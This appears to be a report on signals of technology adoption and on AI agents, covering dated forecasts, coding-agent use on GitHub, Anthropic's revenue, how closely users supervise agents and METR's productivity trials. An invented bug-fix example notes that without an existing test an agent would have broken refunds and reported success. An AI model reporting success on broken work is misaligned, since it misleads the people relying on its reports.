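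QR code menus also show a weakness of repeat use as a signal. *QR Code menus are growing even less popular*, from the polling firm Ipsos, reports that the share of Americans who had used one rose from 42 percent in 2022 to 57 percent in 2023 and 65 percent in the latest survey. Only 37 percent liked the experience, and 58 percent wanted paper menus back. Customers used the codes because restaurants had chosen them, so whether the menus count as a real arrival depends on whether restaurants keep them. When one person chooses a product and another has to use it, an observer needs to measure both whether the buyer renews and whether users avoid it when they can.

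Text messaging does not meet the earlier rule for choosing cases, because hardly anybody had forecast its success. Operators scarcely expected it to become popular, according to ITU News' *Mobile messaging* (2002), which contrasts its user-driven growth with the "huge vendor push" behind WAP. In 1995 the average GSM customer sent 0.4 messages a month. By December 2000 the average was 35, according to ClickZ's *SMS Continues to Take Messaging World by Storm*. Total traffic grew from 1 billion messages a month in April 1999 to more than 16 billion in early 2001, according to the GSM Association's *Fifty billion global text messages in Q1* (2001), which attributes the growth partly to agreements that let customers of different networks text each other.

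The Philippines provided a good test of whether customers would pay for text messages. Operators there included free messages in the monthly subscription, and traffic jumped to more than 18 million messages a day. When they introduced a small charge, traffic kept growing, though the number of customers was growing too. Outside companies mostly arrived after the users. By 2001, television programmes were inviting viewers to vote by text, and one MTV show received up to 25,000 messages a day in a single country.

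The signals were right about 3D television and about text messaging in 2000. They would have been wrong about text messaging in 1995, and about QR codes if the forecast had run to 2022. They show how a technology is doing now much better than they predict how it will do after a change in price, design or circumstances. A favourable reading deserves more weight than an unfavourable one, and observers should repeat an unfavourable reading every year or two.

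### Hindsight and missing evidence

Anyone who fills in these tables already knows how each technology turned out. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Knowing that WAP failed likewise makes D2's figure look decisive, although it came from one operator in the first year of a new service.

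The choice of year leaves plenty of room for hindsight. In March 1980, after VisiCalc's sales had fallen by almost two-thirds in two months, an observer would probably have marked its paid expansion as "mixed". In 1985 an observer could have marked paid expansion as "present" for expert systems, because sales of Lisp machines were rising quickly and few outsiders knew the makers' finances. With those two changes, paid expansion would have pointed to the wrong technology.

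With so few cases, a signal could also separate the groups by luck. There are 56 ways to pick three technologies out of eight, so if exactly three lacked a signal at random, they would be the three false starts one time in 56. Across eleven measures (the five signals and the six shared measures), the chance that at least one would separate the groups perfectly by luck could be as high as 18 percent. The main reason to trust work outside the showcase as a signal is therefore that its mechanism is plausible, and turning any of these signals into a probability requires caution.

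The "unknown" marks are not random either, because companies choose which figures to publish. Cutter's newsletter delayed its 1990 review largely because vendors who had readily shared sales figures in earlier years were now very reluctant to, which it attributed partly to a worse year than several of them had expected. Amazon also kept its cloud profits secret until 2015, but they turned out to be healthy. A company that stops publishing a figure gives more cause for suspicion than one that never published it.

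## What has been promised of AI agents, and what came of the dated promises?

The best-known promise about AI agents was that they would start doing ordinary office work in 2025, and they mostly did not. Promises about programming came much closer to being met. Anthropic's AI was writing nearly all of the company's code by January 2026, a few months after the date its chief executive had given, and at least one careful forecast about coding agents was far too cautious.

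### The first products sold as agents

In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop. The user typed a goal, and GPT-4 listed the steps, carried out the first one with tools such as web search, and used the result to choose the next. Within weeks more than 100,000 people had starred the program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a free bookmark, so the count measured curiosity. People who ran AutoGPT found that it often repeated one step until they stopped it, and they paid OpenAI for every step. Its developers later turned it into a platform where users assemble agents from ready-made blocks, which leaves the model much less to decide.

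Humane's AI Pin, a $700 device that clips to clothing, was one of two gadgets that followed in 2024. It often misidentified objects, overheated and ran out of battery. For a time customers returned more pins than Humane sold, according to Gizmodo's *We Did Not Reach the AI Promised Land in 2024* (2024). In February 2025 HP bought most of the company's assets for $116 million, though Humane had earlier been valued at about $850 million. The pins stopped working ten days later.

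The Rabbit R1, a $200 handheld, had a better claim to be an agent, because its maker, Rabbit, promised that a "large action model" would operate apps for the owner. Buyers found that the software was a version of Android that could also run on a phone. Rabbit released a mode for teaching the device new tasks about half a year late, as a test version. In September 2024 Rabbit's chief executive said that about 5,000 people used the R1 on a given day, out of roughly 100,000 sold.

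Devin recovered from a poor start. The start-up Cognition announced it in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer, with films of it completing real jobs. But in Cognition's own tests, Devin fixed only 13.9 percent of a set of real software problems without help, compared with about 2 percent for the best earlier system. In January 2025 three researchers at Answer.AI, a small AI laboratory, reported that Devin had completed 3 of the 20 tasks they gave it and failed 14, with 3 unclear. Their 15 percent success rate was close to Cognition's figure, so Cognition's tests had been a better guide to Devin's performance than its films. Anyone who dismissed Devin after the January report was wrong within months. Cognition kept improving it, and its annual revenue rate rose from 1 million dollars in September 2024 to 73 million in June 2025.

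### "Join the workforce" in 2025

In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, said ChatGPT would move on to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, credits the slogan "year of agents" to another OpenAI executive, Greg Brockman.

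Altman's "may" makes his sentence almost impossible to refute. A fair test would be whether, by December 2025, companies that did not sell AI were producing measurably more because of agents. For Weil's claim to be true, ordinary customers had to be handing over such errands regularly.

OpenAI tested the second promise itself. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT Agent, which could operate websites and build financial models for subscribers. The Information reports that the product peaked at about 4 million paying weekly users around its launch and fell below 1 million within a few months. OpenAI had aimed for 10 percent of weekly users. The peak was 11 percent of paying users but only 0.6 percent of all ChatGPT users. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. A person who knew the project said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent.

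They also had reason to doubt that it worked. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport describes it spending fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. His *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* concludes that the promise failed because nobody produced an equivalent of the coding agents for other kinds of work. Newport is right about other work, but he treats Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as achievements of earlier years, although both came out in 2025. Agents did join one occupation that year, programming, so Altman's statement was partly true there, while Weil's was false.

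Marc Benioff, the head of the business software company Salesforce, wanted "to empower one billion agents with Agentforce by the end of 2025", according to Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2024* (2024). Agentforce is the company's product for building agents. Benioff had called this a vision, but it had a date and a quantity, and he missed it by a very wide margin. In December 2025 Salesforce reported about 18,500 Agentforce deals, so reaching a billion would have taken some 54,000 agents per deal.

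Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a stronger and a weaker version of the same claim in one month. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could be "a sort of midlevel engineer", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Building AI That Can Write Code Like a Mid-Level Engineer* (2025). He told investors only that 2025 would be the year when it "becomes possible to build" one, Fortune (2025) reported. By December the best agents could do about half of software tasks that take a person five hours, which arguably satisfies the weaker version. But a mid-level engineer also looks after a system for months and decides what needs doing, and no company had an agent that could do all of that.

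*2025 in AI predictions* checked 12 AI forecasts that came due in 2025 and rated one correct, one partly correct and ten false or mostly false. The correct one was a pessimistic forecast by Gary Marcus, and one of the ten was too cautious. The sample is not representative, since people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to be optimists, but its record is worse than that in any of the historical counts of technology forecasts.

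### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The first deadline passed in September 2025.

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or which code counts. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the most charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the forecast, it estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared code. The share was probably closer to 90 percent if one counted scripts that were run once and thrown away. The forecast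 was much further off for professional programmers as a whole. Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before qualifying this to "many teams".

Three months later, the charitable version of the forecast had come true. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Fortune (2026). The blog Daring Fireball had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but concluded in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei's main fault was oversimplifying. So for Anthropic the forecast was between one and five months late, a short delay compared with those of driverless car forecasts.

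It is less clear how much a 90 percent share of AI-written code would raise productivity. Redwood Research guessed that it would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader objected that engineers check merged code, so a share that high ought to mean at least a fourfold gain, but engineers do more than write code. If writing code takes 40 percent of an engineer's week and AI does nine tenths of it instantly, the same work takes 64 percent of a week, and output rises by a factor of 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. A much larger gain would require the other tasks to speed up too.

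OpenAI set more demanding goals in October 2025, when Altman promised an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). OpenAI reached the first goal on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation.

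That ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Interns need direction too, so this is consistent with the promise. But the need for help does affect a forecast by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser that models would "autonomously work for full days" by mid-2026. By February, models could do this about half the time on test tasks, but they usually still needed help in OpenAI's daily work.

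### Karpathy's decade

The best-known forecast on the other side came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving software. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the industry was over-predicting and that this would be "the decade of agents", not the year. He used coding agents daily and found them extremely impressive, but by an agent he meant something like an employee or intern that a manager would choose to give work to. He said models fell short of that because they were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer well, and did not remember what people had told them.

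He admitted that the ten-year estimate was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, including one of his own. At OpenAI in the 2010s, he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, and it failed because the language models it needed did not exist yet. He concluded that people had repeatedly tried to build complete agents before the necessary parts were ready.

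Karpathy's claim can be checked around 2035, and it will have come true if managers routinely choose an agent over hiring somebody for a whole job. The programmer Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he heard the interview, but he noticed that he and Karpathy defined agents differently, so both could be right. Coding agents have since improved fast enough to make a decade look too long for programming. OpenAI's "intern" is weaker evidence about an assistant that learns a job as a new employee would, because the intern's definition covers only well-defined tasks.

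### Forecasts that were too cautious

On 14 January 2026 a researcher at METR, a group that tests AI systems, forecast how long a software task agents would be able to handle by the end of the year. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and an agent can handle a given length if it completes half of such tasks. The best agent at the time could handle tasks of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. The researcher raised the forecast to 24 hours in case progress was speeding up, and gave a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours.

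By February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. The measurement was rough, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. Planned Obsolescence (2026), the researcher's newsletter, called the January forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the December figure would be over 100 hours.

The same researcher had also named ten tasks, giving AI about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of five in 2026 and about a 20 percent chance at each of the other five. Planned Obsolescence scored these forecasts in mid-August.

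| Area | Easier task (80 percent) | Harder task (20 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party for 20: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
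| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an outstanding ten-hour one: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |

The researcher judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected. The forecasts implied five successes by December, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. Three had come, or four counting the mathematics paper, so the table supports the lower end of that range at most. Progress was slower on planning a party, the kind of errand Weil had promised for 2025. In August 2026 the researcher still could not find a case of an agent doing it from start to finish. The researcher acknowledged that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

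An earlier post in Planned Obsolescence scored forecasts made in December 2024 and found them somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. A sceptic who lowered every forecast would have made the revenue error worse.

### Old software under a new name

Gartner (2025) forecast in June that companies would cancel over 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. It also described "agent washing", in which suppliers rebrand chatbots, assistants and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of clicks) as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine, which is fewer than one in ten if "thousands" means at least 2,000.

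In an invented example of relabelling, a bank's chatbot follows a script, so a customer who types "lost card" gets a form. The supplier adds a language model that recognises more ways of saying "lost card" and renames the product an agent. A customer who has lost a card abroad and needs cash by evening still gets the form. A real agent would block the card, look for a way to send money, and ask the customer before sending it. A buyer can tell a relabelled chatbot from an agent by giving it a task that nobody scripted.

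The line between a relabelled product and a new one is not always clear. Salesforce replaced its "copilots" with Agentforce in September 2024, according to Channel Futures' *Dreamforce 2024 Beats the AI, Agentforce Drums* (2024), and the new product could do more than the old one. Humane began promoting its software as an agent for cars and televisions only after its pin had failed. Gartner's announcement does not name the 130 companies or explain how it identified them, and Gartner sells advice on choosing suppliers. Its figure is best read as a sign that relabelling was very common in 2025.

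Relabelling also makes the cancellation forecast hard to interpret. Suppose companies start 1,000 projects, 600 with relabelled software and 400 with real agents. If they cancel half of the first group and a quarter of the second, they cancel 400 projects, or 40 percent, even though three quarters of the real agent projects survive. Cancelled projects also do not prove that a technology has failed. Firms abandoned most of the early expert systems, but rules engines survived.

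Gartner's forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In June 2025 it expected a third of business applications to include agents by 2028. Two months later it predicted "up to 40%" by 2026 (Gartner, 2025). The second forecast concerns "task-specific" agents, which may be a looser category, and any share from zero to 40 percent would fit "up to 40%".

### Claims that are still open

Gartner has not withdrawn the cancellation forecast, and one of its analysts repeated it in Japan in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止* (2026). The Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reports a newer forecast that by 2028, 70 percent of companies will abandon agents that a supplier's own engineers built for them, because costs rise and the companies can't develop the systems once the contract ends. Many expert systems were also abandoned because their upkeep depended on a few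 scarce people, so the forecast's reasoning is plausible.

The boldest open claim is from Anthropic, which told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most of a software engineer's work. In a Deloitte survey, 74 percent of organisations expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027, according to Huxiu's *2027年AI趋势转向结果* (2026).

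Some forecasts cannot be settled. For example, Gartner predicted a $58 billion "shakeup" of the software market by 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gartner predicts AI will upend job markets* (2025), but nobody can say when a market has been shaken up. The other forecasts need stricter wording, so in the table "by 2027" means by the last day of that year, and the table adds thresholds where the forecasters gave none.

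| Forecast | Question | Settled on |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, applications | Do at least 40 percent of the 100 best-selling business applications include an agent that completes a task of several steps? | 31 December 2026 |
| Planned Obsolescence, task length | Can an agent complete half of a set of software tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours? | 31 December 2026 |
| Amodei, engineering | At Anthropic, do agents take most software tasks from request to release without a person correcting them? | 31 January 2027 |
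| Anthropic, powerful AI | Does one system match leading researchers in most sciences and work alone for weeks through any software a person uses? | 31 March 2027 |
| Gartner, cancellations | Of the agent projects that a fixed sample of companies had under way in June 2025, have they cancelled more than 40 percent? | 31 December 2027 |
| Deloitte, use | Do at least 74 percent of the same organisations report moderate or heavy use of agents? | 31 December 2027 |
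| Taylor G. Lunt, a sceptic quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* | Do teams with agents still take more than half as long as teams without them to finish comparable software projects? | 31 December 2027 |
| OpenAI, automated researcher | Can a system choose, run and interpret a research project with people only supervising? | 31 March 2028 |
| Компьютерное Обозрение, on Gartner | Have 70 percent of companies with agents built by a supplier's engineers stopped using them? | 31 December 2028 |

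Several of these questions may go unanswered because nobody collects the data. The METR researcher doubted that colleagues could create enough long tasks to measure agents through the end of 2026. Checking the cancellation forecast would require a list of projects made in 2025, before companies had a reason to leave out the ones they dropped.

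## Are coding agents in real use?

Coding agents are in real use. Programmers run them for hours a week, businesses pay billions of dollars a year for them, and most of the newer public projects that researchers checked in 2026 contain traces of their use. The evidence that they save time is weaker. In the best-known trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, but those tools are now nearly two years old.

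### From request to finished change

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, which Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Much?*. A program called the harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a file search or a command line. The model replies, often with a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, checking with the user first if the action is sensitive, then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until a reply indicates that the task is finished.

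In an invented example, an online shop's total falls below zero when a customer enters two discount codes. A programmer asks an agent to fix the bug and add a test.

1. The harness sends the request along with a file of instructions that the team has written about the project.
2. The model searches the code for "discount" and reads the file that calculates totals.
3. It changes the calculation so that no total can fall below zero, and writes a test that applies two codes.
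4. It runs all the project's tests. An old one fails, because refunds rely on negative totals.
5. It reads the error message, limits the change to purchases and runs the tests again. They all pass.
6. It saves the edits as a commit, a labelled set of changes, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the commit to the shared code.
7. A colleague reads the proposal and merges it or sends it back.

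Without the old test, the agent would have broken refunds and reported success, so how well an agent works depends partly on the project. Long tasks are expensive because the harness resends a growing conversation at every step. The programmer can approve each action or set the harness to accept them all, so two people using the same product can supervise it very differently.

### What agents leave behind on GitHub

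Many coding agents leave traces in the repositories where they are used. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line to each commit that names Claude as co-author, and it reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. Robbes and colleagues wrote 196 rules to detect such files, signatures, branch names and labels from 63 agents, and checked samples by hand. Of 399 flagged commits, 8 looked like false alarms, but a further check found that 3 of those had been flagged correctly.

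They applied the rules to the 128,018 public projects that, on 21 February 2026, had at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months. About 12 percent contained agent files, and 11.5 percent of the others had commits or pull requests from an agent, for a total of 22 percent. Their high estimate, which allows for hidden use, was 29 percent.

In June, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) applied the same rules to projects created since the end of August 2025, and again to the older projects, in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*.

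| April 2026 | Newer projects | Older projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects examined | 12,794 | 127,670 |
| Agent files, including files kept out of the public copy | 60 percent | 15 percent |
| Any trace of an agent | 72 percent | 26 percent |
| Estimate allowing for hidden use | 76 percent | 33 percent |

The last row is corrected for missing agent signatures. Of the newer projects with agent files, 73 percent also had visible agent commits, presumably because the rest had switched the signatures off. Another 1,510 projects had agent commits but no files. If signatures are missing just as often among projects without files, those 1,510 represent about 2,060 projects (1,510 / 0.732). Adding the 7,680 projects with files gives 9,740, or 76 percent of the sample.

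The share of older projects with agent traces rose from 22 to 26 percent in about six weeks. This is a more reliable sign of growth than the gap between older and newer projects, because both measurements covered nearly the same projects. Projects in the newer sample had at most seven months to reach 100 commits, and an agent can produce commits much faster than a person, so the threshold favours projects that use agents, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge. One individual had 110 projects with agent traces, more than Microsoft, so the number of projects is a poor guide to the number of programmers. The sample also contains no private company code.

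Many of the newer projects are themselves about AI agents, and labels such as "ai-agents", "claude-code" and "agent-skills" dominate the sample. The follow-up does not report how many such projects there are, but their effect can be bounded. If they made up half of the newer projects and all of them used an agent, 44 percent of the other newer projects would still have to use one, well above the 26 percent for older projects. The gap would disappear only if they made up more than 60 percent of the newer projects.

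Undetected agent use makes estimates of adoption too low. Commits that appeared to be human work added a median of 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the newer ones. Robbes and colleagues find such a jump implausible and suspect that agents wrote many of the commits in the newer projects. That is likely, but people also add code in larger pieces when a project is just starting, which may explain part of the difference.

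### Do programmers keep using them?

Claude Code's weekly users doubled between 1 January and mid-February 2026, but the total can grow even when many users quit. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a better measure, an average of 20 hours of use per user each week. That is half an ordinary working week, though a few people who run agents all day could raise the average considerably.

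The GitHub data provide an independent check. Of the newer projects with agent instruction files, 35 percent had changed them in more than 20 commits, compared with 15 percent of the older ones. That many changes suggest sustained use rather than a brief trial. Among projects that had adopted agents, 41 percent of the newer ones and 21 percent of the older ones had an agent's signature on more than a fifth of their commits.

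These figures are much stronger than the usage figures for WAP in 2000, though none of them measures the share of new users who are still active a year later, which would be the best test.

### Who pays, and how much of it is for coding?

Anthropic's share offering in the autumn of 2026 made its accounts public. The company sells Claude Code and also sells access to its models to other firms, including makers of rival coding agents.

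| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year after the third quarter of 2025, when it was 1.4 billion dollars. Growth then slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The quarterly increase in dollars also fell, from 6.8 billion to 5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts explain little of the slowdown. They took about 600 million dollars off third-quarter revenue, and without them growth would have been about 52 percent.

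Anthropic's third-quarter loss looks worse than it was. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributes the loss mainly to 5.0 billion dollars of computing rented at short notice and 2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about 1.4 billion. Customers' payments therefore roughly cover the company's running costs, which was not true of OpenAI in 2024.

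Existing customers are also buying more. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning that customers were spending about nine times as much as the same group had spent a year earlier. If that ratio applied to all customers' quarterly spending, those who were already buying in 2025 would account for nearly three quarters of the third quarter's revenue. About 250 customers had each spent at least 10 million dollars over the previous year.

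The share of this that comes from coding is harder to estimate. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) put Claude Code's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at more than 2.5 billion dollars, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* reports that the company's total run-rate was then 14 billion dollars, so Claude Code's share was about 18 percent. If that share held, Claude Code would have brought in about 3 billion dollars in the third quarter.

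The true share for coding is probably much higher, because 18 percent leaves out firms that buy Anthropic's models to run their own coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions its models took through that route. A share of actions does not translate directly into a share of revenue, since coding involves many small steps. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that business users of Claude who do not write code spend little, averaging less than 75 dollars a month.

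Other companies' figures also suggest that coding agents are in real use. In November 2025 the maker of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, announced that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Microsoft reported 4.7 million paying subscribers to GitHub Copilot in January 2026, though some may use only its older feature, which completes lines of code.

Some of the spending may not last. A consultant told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story is second-hand, but it shows how a bill can grow without anyone deciding that the work is worth the money. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has committed to spending about 895 billion dollars, mostly on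 computing. Symbolics made a similar mistake on a tiny scale with its office leases. Overcommitment could ruin a supplier of coding agents even if programmers kept using such agents.

### How closely do people supervise them?

Anthropic's study of autonomy measured how long Claude Code works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between the start of October 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Most use therefore still consists of short exchanges, and the growth in independence came from a very small share of the work.

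People also let Claude Code act without any approvals more often as they gain experience, from about 20 percent of the time among those with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers checking each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who dislike approving actions may also be more likely to stay for 750 sessions.

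Supervision also falls as tasks get more complex, at least among firms that build on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. It gives three arguments. First, the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping at each model release, which suggests that users' trust and habits limited their length. Second, in METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, yet hardly any turns lasted more than 42 minutes. Third, within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session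 fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The comparison with METR's tests is the weakest argument, as Anthropic partly concedes. METR's figure measures how long a task takes a person, and an agent may finish the same task in minutes. Users also have good reason to keep watching an agent that fails half the time. Anthropic's internal figures are the most persuasive, since fewer interventions went with better results. But its staff know the product unusually well, so their results may not be typical of other users. There is probably some overhang, but its size is unknown.

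The later study of expertise looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had around four prompts, each leading to about ten actions. On the five levels of autonomy described earlier, the typical user is a collaborator or consultant, well short of an observer.

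Human help per unit of work seems to be falling, but nobody has measured it completely. A full measure would also count the time spent writing instructions, reviewing the agent's code and repairing it months later. Neither of Anthropic's studies covers what happens to the code after a session ends.

### Work that the makers did not choose

Coding agents have spread well beyond their makers' demonstration projects. Robbes and colleagues found them in projects written in many programming languages and in established organisations, and larger, more mature projects adopted them at similar rates to small ones. In the April data, 31 percent of Microsoft's 934 older projects had agent files, as did 17 percent of Amazon's 415 and 11 percent of Google's 626. Microsoft and Google both sell coding agents, so their adoption is weaker evidence, but the pattern is broad enough not to depend on these two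 companies.

The study of expertise also tests this among people who are not programmers. An AI model read each transcript and inferred the user's occupation where it could. It counted a session as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or a saved commit. Among sessions that produced code, 34 percent were verified successes for people in software jobs and 29 percent for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group.

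Knowing the subject mattered more. Novices at a task reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, while people with at least intermediate knowledge did so in 28 to 33 percent. These figures are low partly because the standard was strict, and more than 90 percent of sessions in the more knowledgeable group succeeded at least in part. A model judged both the users' expertise and the results, and it may have rated some users as more expert only because they described their problem clearly.

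Kumar and colleagues, in a study summarised by Robbes and colleagues, observed 19 programmers using Cursor. Those who handed over a whole task did worse than those who split it into parts, and the main obstacle was that the agent lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the project. The instruction files on GitHub are meant to supply that knowledge. Someone has to keep them up to date, as DEC's staff had to do with XCON's rules, but the files are written in ordinary prose, and about three quarters of the newer projects that had them kept five or fewer.

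### Products that depend on coding agents

The amount of outside development on a new technology has been a poor guide to whether it has really arrived, so where the developers' money comes from matters more than how many of them there are. The 63 agents that Robbes and colleagues could detect are a sign of competition, and dozens of them now read the same kind of instruction file, AGENTS.md. Cursor is better evidence of real use because its maker bought models from Anthropic and OpenAI, built its own product around them and collected a billion dollars a year from customers, much as i-mode's publishers earned money from readers.

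The dominance of agent projects on GitHub is more ambiguous. Robbes and colleagues call it "dogfooding", or using a product to improve it. Programmers who build tools for other programmers who use agents may be meeting a real need, or they could be repeating the 1980s, when sales of tools for building expert systems rose faster than the number of useful systems. The second possibility is less likely because agents have also spread in older projects on unrelated subjects.

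### Do the agents save time?

People can keep paying for a tool that does not make them faster if they believe it does. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI made programmers faster. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor with Anthropic models. Because the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill could not explain the result.

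Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer. Robbes and colleagues report that the programmers accepted only 44 percent of the code the AI generated and spent 9 percent of their time waiting for it. They add that the tools of early 2025 had limited abilities and that the programmers did not let them work alone.

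The result contrasts with an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which 95 programmers wrote a small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then only completed code, finished 55 percent faster than those without it. The researchers chose a self-contained task that required no knowledge of an existing project. In METR's trial the programmers brought their own work and knew the code very well, so the AI had less to contribute. Both results can be right, because the measured effect on productivity depends heavily on who chooses the task.

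METR's trial had only 16 participants, and the margin of error for the slowdown it measured ran from about 2 to 39 percent. Its most lasting finding is that programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them therefore deserve little weight.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. A more basic problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI.

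This would bias the result against AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and an agent would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20 percent, but if the programmer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were too weak to say by how much, and it set out to redesign the experiment. The refusals are good evidence of repeat use but weaker evidence of a benefit, since the programmers in the original trial had also felt faster.

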